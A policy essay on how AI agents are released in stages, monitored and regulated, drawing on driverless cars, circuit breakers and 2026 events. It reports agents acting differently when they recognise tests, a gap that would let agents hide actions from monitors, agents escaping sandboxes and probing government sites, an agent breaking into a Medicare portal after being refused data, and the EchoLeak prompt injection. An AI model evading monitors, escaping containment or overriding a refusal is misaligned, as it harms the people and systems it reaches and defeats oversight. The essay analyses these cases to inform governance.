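Copies of one model can all fail together. If 1,000 agents run for ten days, the developer has 10,000 agent-days of experience, but a fault that hits every copy at once has had only ten days to appear. Ten days without such a failure are compatible with a 26% chance of one each day. To rule out a rate of more than one shared failure a year, the developer would need about three years without one, however many agents it ran.

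Some dangerous conditions are rare or absent in a small or short trial. A 300-day trial that starts in January ends before the Christmas rush. Fraudsters have little reason to study an agent with 10,000 users but good reason once it has a million.

Developers also change their products. If the shopping agent gets a new model every month, each version collects only 300,000 agent-days in the town, too few to rule out ten severe incidents a day among a million agents. The count of agent-days should restart when the agent gets a new model or access to a new payment system, unless the developer can explain why the old evidence still applies. It need not restart for a change as small as correcting a spelling mistake in a menu.

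Agents may behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who drew up research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describe behaviour that undermines human control as "a major challenge to safety testing in practice" and give awareness of being tested as an example. Good behaviour in a test that agents can recognise is therefore weak evidence of how they will behave in ordinary use. This is a reason to collect most evidence from real orders under tight limits, although agents might still behave differently once the limits are removed.

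A trial can also look clean because nobody noticed the incidents. If monitoring catches half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*, and if it catches one in ten, the bound is 30/*n*. Better monitoring can therefore lower the bound as much as making the trial ten times longer.

### The precedent of driverless cars

California has used a staged system for driverless cars for years. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. Companies that test must report collisions within ten days and state each year how often the software or the driver ended automatic driving. To test without a driver, they also need a communication link to the car and a plan for dealing with police and firefighters. Another state agency, the Public Utilities Commission, decides whether a company may carry paying passengers.

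Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, lost its place in this system within three months. On 10 August 2023 the commission allowed it to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. About a week later one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and Cruise halved its fleet at the DMV's request. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it pulled over.

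On 24 October the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, because officials had not at first learned of the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection but had not mentioned the dragging, although more than 100 employees knew of it. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so the suspension sent it back one stage. It never regained the driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

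The DMV could act because it knew who owned the cars and where they operated. But it had no fixed threshold for suspension, and it depended on the company to describe the crash honestly.

Waymo, a sister company of Google, is an example of the system working well. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's own researchers estimated that its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. But this record did not reveal every weakness the cars shared. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights, and so many Waymo cars sent remote staff requests for confirmation at once that some stopped and blocked junctions. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

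No permit system can wait for proof that the worst accidents are rare enough, because collecting it would take too long. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research organisation, calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they kill no more often than American drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The DMV's 2025 draft rules require at least 50,000 test miles before a company moves up a stage. By the 3/*n* rule, even if a company drove those miles without an accident, its true rate could still be one every 17,000 miles. Regulators therefore have to learn from minor collisions and near misses, which happen often enough to measure.

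California still used separate permits for testing and deploying self-driving cars in 2026. Since 1 July, a state law has let police report a driverless car's traffic violation to its manufacturer, because there is no driver to fine. Emergency services can order a company to keep its fleet out of an area, and the company must pass on the order within two minutes.

### The precedent of market circuit breakers

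American stock markets are closer to a population of agents, since many firms' algorithms trade with one another there. After the flash crash of 2010, regulators extended and tightened automatic pauses, known as circuit breakers. Under the rules in force since 2013, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. If it falls 20%, trading stops for the rest of the day. Exchanges also pause trading in a single share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds.

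The 7% threshold stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Each time, the market reopened after 15 minutes and did not reach the 13% threshold that day. Nobody knows whether the pauses prevented a worse fall, but everyone knew in advance how large a fall would stop trading and for how long.

Since 2011, regulators have also required brokers to check orders before they reach the market and block any that exceed a customer's credit limit or look like errors. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of eight servers and left old code on the eighth. Its system flooded the market with orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The regulator found that Knight's controls were inadequate and that staff had received 97 automatic e-mails about the fault before trading opened but had not acted on them.

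Badly chosen triggers can cause new problems. On 24 August 2015 American exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds 1,278 times, which made it harder for traders to work out what some funds were worth. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes when the market fell 5% and stopped it entirely at 7%. The market hit both limits on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities then abandoned the system. Many observers thought that investors had rushed to sell before trading stopped. People adapt to a trigger, so its designers need to test it with people who know what sets it off.

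### Why agents are harder to stage

Many AI agents have no equivalent of a driverless car's number plate, permit holder and approved area, or of the broker and exchange that handle a share order. No public register lists these agents, and they can work from any country and move between websites in seconds. Responsibility for a single agent is also often split.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the example of an agent that is asked to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer could have made it more reliable. The company running the product could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have refused to let the agent spend money. The airline could have asked for a person's consent. Because each can blame the others, Shavit and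 colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm.

The airline's position suggests that service providers could take the exchange's place. Agents usually act through a bank, an online shop, an e-mail provider or a hosting company, and any of these can set limits without inspecting the agent's model. For example, a bank could reject any payment that takes an agent's total above €500 a day, much as a broker blocks a faulty order. Pausing payments at the bank would also stop agents whose owners had forgotten them.

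This works only for actions that pass through such a gatekeeper. It would not stop an agent from publishing insults on its owner's website. Nobody can recall published weights, so nearly all the staging for these releases has to happen before publication.

### What monitoring needs

A release stage can produce evidence only if someone can trace an effect to the agent that caused it. Traceable identity, one of the ten technical principles, is meant to make this possible. An agent's identifier should also show which version it runs. If a shop receives 400 strange orders in an hour, identifiers show whether they came from one faulty agent or from 400 copies of the same model. The shop doesn't need the customer's name for this. The bank or the agent's operator can hold the name and disclose it only for an investigation.

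Qi and colleagues recommend keeping the records that investigators rely on in "tamper-evident" logs, where any later change leaves a trace, and removing personal details where possible. They cite EchoLeak, a flaw, since repaired, in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker could send an e-mail with hidden instructions that made the assistant expose data without the user clicking on anything. A victim may never notice such an attack, so a complaints line would not help.

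Incident reports let companies learn from each other's mistakes, and they should include near misses because these are far more common than disasters. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed its agents' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Some of those organisations may not have known that an agent had been in their systems. A duty to report is therefore weak if it covers only harms somebody has already complained about.

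Outside researchers can check whether the monitoring works. In a pilot review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi welcomes this promise but argues that the companies have not fully kept it, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

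Accident reports will miss slow social change, because it may involve no single event that anyone would report. If the shopping agent pushes up prices for households without an agent by 0.3% a month, prices will be 11% higher after three years without ever triggering an alarm set at 1% a month. The developer should therefore compare the current price with the price before release as well as with last month's. Other measures of slow change could include how many local shops have closed, how many customers can still order without an agent, and how often people read an order before approving it. Someone has to record all of these before the release, because the starting point can't be measured afterwards.

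Bengio and colleagues propose a similar approach for mental health, with real-world trials and a gradual rollout modelled on clinical trials. Monitoring a whole population of agents is harder than monitoring one. Companies can already log an agent's actions, but nobody has a standard way to detect when thousands of agents from different companies are pushing each other towards a bad result.

### Setting a stop trigger

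A usable trigger specifies what people will monitor, the threshold for action, who must act, what they must halt and what would allow a restart. Setting the threshold means trading off false alarms against slow reactions.

Suppose the 10,000 households normally report a total of five wrong orders above €200 each week, and the reports arrive independently. A trigger of ten reports in a week will go off by chance once or twice a year, and will take about two weeks on average to detect a fault that doubles the true rate. A trigger of 15 reports will almost never cause a false alarm, but it will take about 12 weeks to detect the same fault.

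The developer can use both. At 10 reports, no new households join and someone investigates. At 15, half the agents stop. A leaked address or an order outside the permitted shops should stop all of them immediately, since one case shows that containment has failed. These levels resemble the stock market's 7%, 13% and 20% thresholds, where a smaller fall in prices triggers a milder response.

The duty to act matters as much as the number that triggers it. Knight's staff had 97 warnings and no rule for responding to them. OpenAI's staff traced an alert to an unauthorised message board weeks before the Hugging Face attack and let the test continue. A trigger with a required response would have taken the decision away from people who were busy and had a reason to continue.

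### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work during 2026. Most of the pauses affected training and internal use, not agents already on sale. The pauses are still relevant to release because agents can reach outsiders before anyone releases them, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

| Pause | What set it off | What the company halted | Condition for resuming | Status in early December 2026 |
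|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The attack on Hugging Face | Some training of its newest models | OpenAI's own decision | Over |
| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | Repairs after agents had tried to break out | Over since 1 October |
| Anthropic, November | No incident, but a higher safety standard | Pretraining of its next model | Progress that satisfies Anthropic | In force until at least January |
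| Anthropic, announced in November | Concern that safety work was falling behind | General release of new frontier models | Safety measures that keep pace | In force at the end of November |

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a pause in its AI training, a month after it had noticed an autonomous cyberattack. Only part of the training stopped (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI moved resources to safety during the pause.

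In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to reach the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* connects the pause to another discovery, that agents had been probing government websites, and notes that it was the second in three months. OpenAI then set teams of agents to break out of its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, some escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It also found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors, but that doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

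Training resumed after 11 days, and the public learned the details three weeks later. In their separate review, METR and Redwood had found weaknesses. OpenAI said it had repaired all those that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that neither organisation had verified this.

Anthropic postponed training without waiting for an incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable but that companies should slow down. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic decided to require better alignment and security than it had, so it postponed pretraining, the initial and most expensive part of training, from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over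 safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by then.

Dozens of engineers have moved to safety work because of the delay, more than 100 other employees are following them, and Anthropic has repaired over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some of the lost time. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has also paused general releases of new frontier models, after releasing several in the preceding months.

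Only one of Anthropic's measures works like a rule fixed in advance. After training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable successors (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic decides which models count. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so the company could drop the waiting period.

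In each of these cases, the company that had caused the risk decided when to stop and when it had done enough to restart. The pauses still mattered, because Anthropic gave up time in a close race and OpenAI shut down valuable work twice. In September OpenAI also dropped the planned launch of the successor to its GPT-6 Astra model after worse results in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). But outsiders could not have predicted any of these decisions from a published threshold, and they could not have made the company stop if it had preferred to continue.

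On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers agree on a common limit to their models' capability and on what they must demonstrate before going beyond it, such as a better way of monitoring models. One possible measure of capability is how well a model predicts the next piece of text. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, the prediction error, measured on a logarithmic scale, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki expects new capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they would be.

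The measure is precise, but it has the same weakness as a limit on training compute. Companies use different data, so their scores are hard to compare, and later training can make a model more capable without changing its score. Pachocki therefore wants to use several measures together. Exame stresses that the limit is his proposal and that no company has adopted it. Amodei's proposed law would similarly block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety also improves, but he doesn't specify the thresholds in his essay.

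A trigger based on behaviour would be easier to write now. OpenAI could commit to halting all training that uses tools as soon as any agent reaches the internet without permission, and to restarting only after an outside evaluator has verified the repair. In September this rule would have led to much the same pause, but an evaluator who did not need the model finished would have decided when training could restart.

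## Who is entitled to decide, and what does the law already require?

During the pauses of 2026, the companies that ran the risky agents decided when to stop and restart them. The people affected by the agents have a better claim to decide, just as patients decide whether to join a medical trial. But nobody can ask all of them, so someone has to decide on their behalf.

### Why individual consent fails

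Van de Poel gives three reasons why individual consent rarely works for a new technology. Nobody can list everyone it may affect. A single refusal would block the project, however much everyone else would gain. And some of the information people need may not exist yet, because nobody knows all the risks.

The veto is a problem mainly when people share a risk. Someone who worries about nanoparticles in sunscreen can buy another brand, but everyone who lives near a chemical plant faces the same risk of an explosion. Suppose a town has 10,000 adults, and each is 99.9% likely to accept a trial of shopping agents that may change local prices. The chance that all of them accept is about one in 22,000 (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰).

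Martin and Schinzinger, who described engineering as a social experiment, proposed consent by proxy for such cases. The developer would widely publish what a rational person would need to know, in terms people can understand. A group would then consent on behalf of many people with similar interests, concerns and exposure to the risk. For the agent that negotiates rents, the group might be a tenants' association.

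Van de Poel points out that they don't say whether the group must be unanimous. If it must, one member can still veto everything. If a majority is enough, the outvoted members have not consented in any ordinary sense. Someone also has to select the group, and a tenants' association may represent its members better than it represents people who rent a room without a contract.

Van de Poel therefore replaces consent with approval by a democratically legitimate body. To protect people from the majority, he adds that those affected should be informed, have a say and be able to withdraw. He leaves open how to organise the public debate. His solution works best when the effects stay within the area that the body represents, as in a trial that a city council approves for its own city. But an agent on the internet can affect people elsewhere, whose representatives do not know it exists.

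### How Australians learned of the Medicare breach

In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public product. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The table is based on Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on e-mails and text messages that the government released in November.

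| Date (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the e-mail in a daily check | 84 |
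| 19 September | The prime minister's office knows | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |

The harm seems to have been small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports OpenAI's statement that the agent had accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no sign of access to patient records. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". But the agent got around the portal operator's refusal to give it certain information. No Australian had any say in the test, and people who might have worried about their medical records learned of it more than three months later, from a press conference in New York.

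OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A notification deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to notify the government within 15 days of recording the incident, the e-mail would have arrived by 27 August, two weeks earlier. But more than half of the 97 days passed before OpenAI had recorded anything, and only better monitoring could have shortened that period.

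A government taskforce is considering whether anyone committed a crime. Australian law prohibits breaking into computers, but such offences usually depend on what a person knew or intended. OpenAI says its models did things the company had not intended. The government plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

### Who could decide?

The table compares six possible decision-makers. The ratings are rough, and an underfunded regulator or a captured legislature would do worse than shown.

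| Decision-maker | Knowledge | Conflict of interest | Speed | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Best on the product, weaker on its effects on outsiders | Earns money from the release | Days | None over non-users |
| Users | Know their own needs, rarely the effects on others | Get the benefit while others bear some of the cost | Immediate | Over their own affairs only |
| Expert regulator | Good if developers must share their tests | May rely on the industry for staff and information | Weeks or months | Comes from the legislature |
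| Legislature | General, with help from hearings and lobbyists | Campaign donors and the next election | Often years | Strong, but only inside its borders |
| Citizens' assembly | Learns from the experts it hears | Small if members are chosen by lot | Months | A fair sample of the public, but nobody elected it |
| International body | Limited to what governments share | Rivalry between countries | Often years | Crosses borders, but is remote from voters |

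Current rules often leave the choice to users. Linnet Taylor objects in Issues in Science and Technology that much regulation makes individuals responsible for AI safety, even though they are the people being experimented on. A user can decide whether to let an agent spend their money, but cannot accept a risk on behalf of the shop, the neighbours or a foreign health agency.

Citizens' assemblies are a less familiar way to decide. In Ireland, 99 randomly selected citizens began discussing abortion in November 2016 and recommended a change in April 2017. Voters approved a change in a referendum in May 2018. An assembly could, for example, decide how much risk a country should accept from AI agents that make purchases, but it would be too slow to rule on each monthly update to them.

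In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago tested a way to consult more people. An AI agent interviews each person and argues for them in a discussion with other agents. The 746 participants used this to divide a budget between AI safety priorities. They preferred it to giving their views to a single AI system, but most preferred taking part in the discussion themselves.

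The method could also give more political influence to people with better models or cleverer instructions. In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, agents had more influence on the result if their owners told them to write longer messages or cooperate less, and the choice of model mattered too. In another 1,000 discussions, about rules for swarms of agents, the agents agreed so easily that each discussion ended at the earliest possible round. People would probably have argued for longer. The study doesn't show how the method compares with a real assembly, because even the people who spoke for themselves were talking to AI agents.

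These strengths suggest dividing the work. A legislature, perhaps after hearing an assembly, can decide which risks are acceptable, and a regulator can apply that decision to particular agents. Developers would supply the evidence but would not make the final judgment about it.

### The most optimistic developer decides

If several developers are each free to release a risky agent, the agent gets released as soon as one of them thinks it is a good idea. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the "unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper. It can occur even if every developer is honest and wants to benefit society.

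Suppose five developers have built the same agent. Releasing it would cost society €10 million, but they don't know that. Each developer estimates the agent's value to society, and the estimates vary around the true value with a standard deviation of €10 million. A developer that expects a benefit releases the agent. The table compares this agent with one that would benefit society by €10 million, under four rules for deciding whether to release it.

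| Rule | Chance that the harmful agent comes out | Chance that the useful agent comes out |
|---|---|---|
| One developer decides alone | 16% | 84% |
| Any of the five may release it | 58% | More than 99.9% |
| Three of the five must agree | 3% | 97% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

With 20 developers who may each release the agent, the chance that a harmful one is released rises to 97%. With five developers, the chance rises from 58% to 84% if each overestimates the benefit by €5 million because it will earn money from the release.

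The last rule in the table stops nearly every harmful release but, like individual consent, it also stops most of the useful ones. A majority vote does well on both counts, provided the developers' mistakes are independent. If all five rely on the same misleading study, voting helps much less.

Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that developers take one another's judgement into account. If four well-informed developers have decided against a release, a fifth should suspect that it has overestimated the benefit. A competitor may hold back for other reasons, though, such as a lack of money.

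The curse is most dangerous when nobody can reverse the release, as with published weights, because no regulator can correct one developer's mistake afterwards.

### The case for open permission

The table also supports the opposite policy. A single regulator with the same information as one developer would block the useful agent 16% of the time, while five developers free to decide for themselves would almost never block it. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), Adam Thierer argued that people should generally be free to try new technologies and that society should deal with problems as they arise, unless someone can make a compelling case that serious harm will follow.

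OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki have made a similar argument for releasing AI widely. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), they wrote that the future is safer if power is widely distributed, so that more people can help society withstand and recover from disruption. They compare AI to cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws without anyone having to stop driving.

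The comparison with driving is a fair reply to people who want to ban all agents, but it also supports more regulation than most agents now face, since drivers need a licence and cars need number plates. A dangerous agent, unlike a dangerous driver, could also make a thousand copies of itself overnight.

Evans and colleagues argue that efforts to prevent a single all-powerful AI may target a technology that will never exist. They prefer many AI systems that check one another. For example, a labour ministry's AI could audit a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI could check the risk assessments that a government department uses. This could help regulators keep up with fast software. But somebody must still give the ministry access to the hiring software and the power to stop it, so these checks don't remove the need to decide who has authority.

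Competition also lets users who dislike one shopping agent switch to another. People affected by an agent they don't use lack that option, so the case for open permission is strongest when an agent's effects fall mostly on the people who chose it.

### What the law prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, is the broadest prohibition discussed here. Among other things, it bans AI that manipulates people into seriously harmful decisions, exploits the vulnerability of children or disabled people, or scores people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. It also bans using AI to recognise emotions at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

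Most of the prohibitions in Article 5 of the EU AI Act ban particular uses of AI. An agent that copies itself onto rented servers does not violate Article 5 just by doing so, although campaigners for red lines would prohibit it.

An Illinois law of August 2025 bans anyone from offering therapy by AI and bars licensed therapists from leaving therapeutic decisions to it. Therapists may still use AI for office work. Before using it to record or transcribe sessions, they must explain what it is for and get the patient's written consent. Individual consent works here because the therapist knows whom to ask.

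### What the law requires of permitted models

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025. The law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must then test the model, including with simulated attacks; assess and reduce risks to the EU; protect the model against theft; and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026.

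California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Meta's Llama 3.1, which took about 4 × 10²⁵, is above the European threshold but below this one. Developers of covered models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of such risks from using their models internally. They don't need permission to release a model.

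Under the Californian act, developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to evade the developer's controls, that can count without any injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so it might not qualify.

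New York's RAISE Act is similar, but developers have only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 its reporting duties were not yet in force.

China has regulated human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, since July 2026. These services imitate a person's character and manner and offer emotional interaction. The draft published in December 2025 would have required providers to remind users that they were talking to AI, and would have required a safety assessment once a service reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

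The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the company's board. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding. A company that ignored it might be embarrassed but would face no penalty under the accord itself.

### Does the law reach whole populations of agents?

Most of these rules apply to one model, company or use at a time. The table groups them by whether they come closest to permitting, monitoring or preventing a system.

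| Rule | Closest verdict | Does it cover a population of agents? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Prevent | No, but it does count harm to groups of people |
| Illinois therapy law | Prevent, with exceptions | No, it covers one use |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Permit on conditions | Partly, because a model's reach matters |
| China's rules on human-like services | Permit on conditions | No, although the draft counted a service's users |
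| California's frontier act | Permit and monitor | No, it covers each developer's models |
| New York's RAISE Act | Permit and monitor, from 2027 | No, it covers each developer's models |
| White House accord | Voluntary promises | No, it covers each company's controls |

EU law comes closest to regulating large-scale systems of AI agents. The Commission can classify a model below the training-compute threshold as a systemic risk partly because of how many people use it, and the law presumes a wide reach if at least 10,000 businesses in the EU have access. The voluntary code of practice for such models also lists collusion and miscoordination with other AI systems as possible sources of risk. But each developer assesses only its own model. If ten companies' shopping agents together drive up prices, these rules make no one responsible for the combined effect.

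Laws about particular markets can work better. Since January 2026, California's competition law has specifically prohibited companies from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. This covers competitors who agree to let the same software set their prices. It probably doesn't cover two petrol stations whose separate algorithms learned to keep prices high without any agreement.

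Some rules also help people who never chose to deal with an agent. Since August 2026, EU law has required developers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A Californian law from 2019 prohibits using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Neither rule would have helped the staff of the Australian portal, because the agent dealt with a server, not a person.

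### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The state accuses the company of testing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards, and of misleading the public about their safety. According to KPBS, the state claims in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California also accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigation and discouraging staff from speaking up. No court had ruled on these allegations by early December.

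OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. Anthropic and Meta have indeed found break-ins by their own systems. This could justify suing more companies, but it does not show that OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

The reported claims use two older kinds of law, on public nuisance and on unfair or fraudulent business practices. In California, public nuisance covers harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people at once, even if some suffer more than others, so the state doesn't have to find a separate victim for each claim. OpenAI can argue that the law was meant for things like polluted rivers, and the court has to decide how broadly it applies.

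California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Such an order could impose conditions on testing, which most rules about product releases don't cover. But it would come months or years after the attack and would bind only OpenAI.

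At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI over its chatbot, which they say has harmed children and encouraged some people to kill themselves. Those cases concern a product and its users, while the new one is mainly about agents that OpenAI had not put on the market.

### Washington or the states?

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by early December. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes the dispute over whether a federal law should replace state laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wants states to keep testing different approaches while the federal government handles catastrophic risks. He objects to a proposed three-year block on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who represents technology companies, replies that conflicting rules are especially expensive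 for small firms. For example, some states require proof of a user's age but restrict the personal data that could provide it.

The arguments for state rules and for federal rules both apply to agents. States can learn from one another's mistakes, but an agent that works on the internet is not confined to one state. A federal minimum would keep the benefit of state experiments as long as states could add stricter rules.

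The main bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, is moving in this direction. Introduced in July, it covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The original version would have stopped states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. In November one of the bill's two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). Her Republican co-sponsor had not yet agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026)). The new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement.

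Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take over in January 2027. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That gives Congress some mandate to act, though the poll question combined safety with complaints about electricity bills and building sites. A Republican president can still veto what Congress passes.

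The president has tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 set up a group of government lawyers whose only task is to challenge them in court. The privacy group EPIC argues that a president cannot abolish state laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026)). A lawsuit can have an effect before a court rules on it. Colorado replaced its AI act with a weaker one while it faced lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

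### The dispute over pacing

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between governments. The evaluators would reduce the developers' advantage in knowledge, but an evaluator who found a problem couldn't stop a release unless a contract or law gave them that power.

Coordination among companies would reduce the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic company could no longer decide alone. But competitors who agree to slow down may break competition law, which treats many agreements to limit output as cartels. Leading companies could also use a slowdown to protect themselves from newer ones. A legislature could permit safety agreements and have a regulator check that companies don't use them to fix prices.

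Employees see risks that outsiders don't, but can lose their jobs for talking about them. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, mostly from OpenAI, published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wanted to be able to report dangers anonymously to their company's board, regulators and independent experts, and to warn the public if that failed. California's frontier act protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but its main protection covers only those whose job includes managing such risks. An engineer with other duties who notices agents leaving messages for one another may have to rely on weaker, general laws.

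President Trump opposes slowing down. After meeting Xi Jinping in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argues that a technological lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. This is a serious objection to an American slowdown that China does not join. It is a weaker objection to monitoring and containment, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were American, and a lead over China did not stop them.

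The US and Chinese governments agreed in September to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. They published nearly identical texts, although Washington's called the subject "super intelligence" and Beijing's called it AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). Before the next summit, Bessent said he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

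The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This is broader than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but his account leaves open what counts as "major" and how either side could check that the other complies. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called more generally for guarding against safety risks and keeping AI under human control.

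Neither result limits which commercial agents a company may release. The incident channel could help if an agent from one country attacked the other's hospitals or banks, because a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. But it connects only two governments, so Australia would still have had to wait for OpenAI's e-mail.
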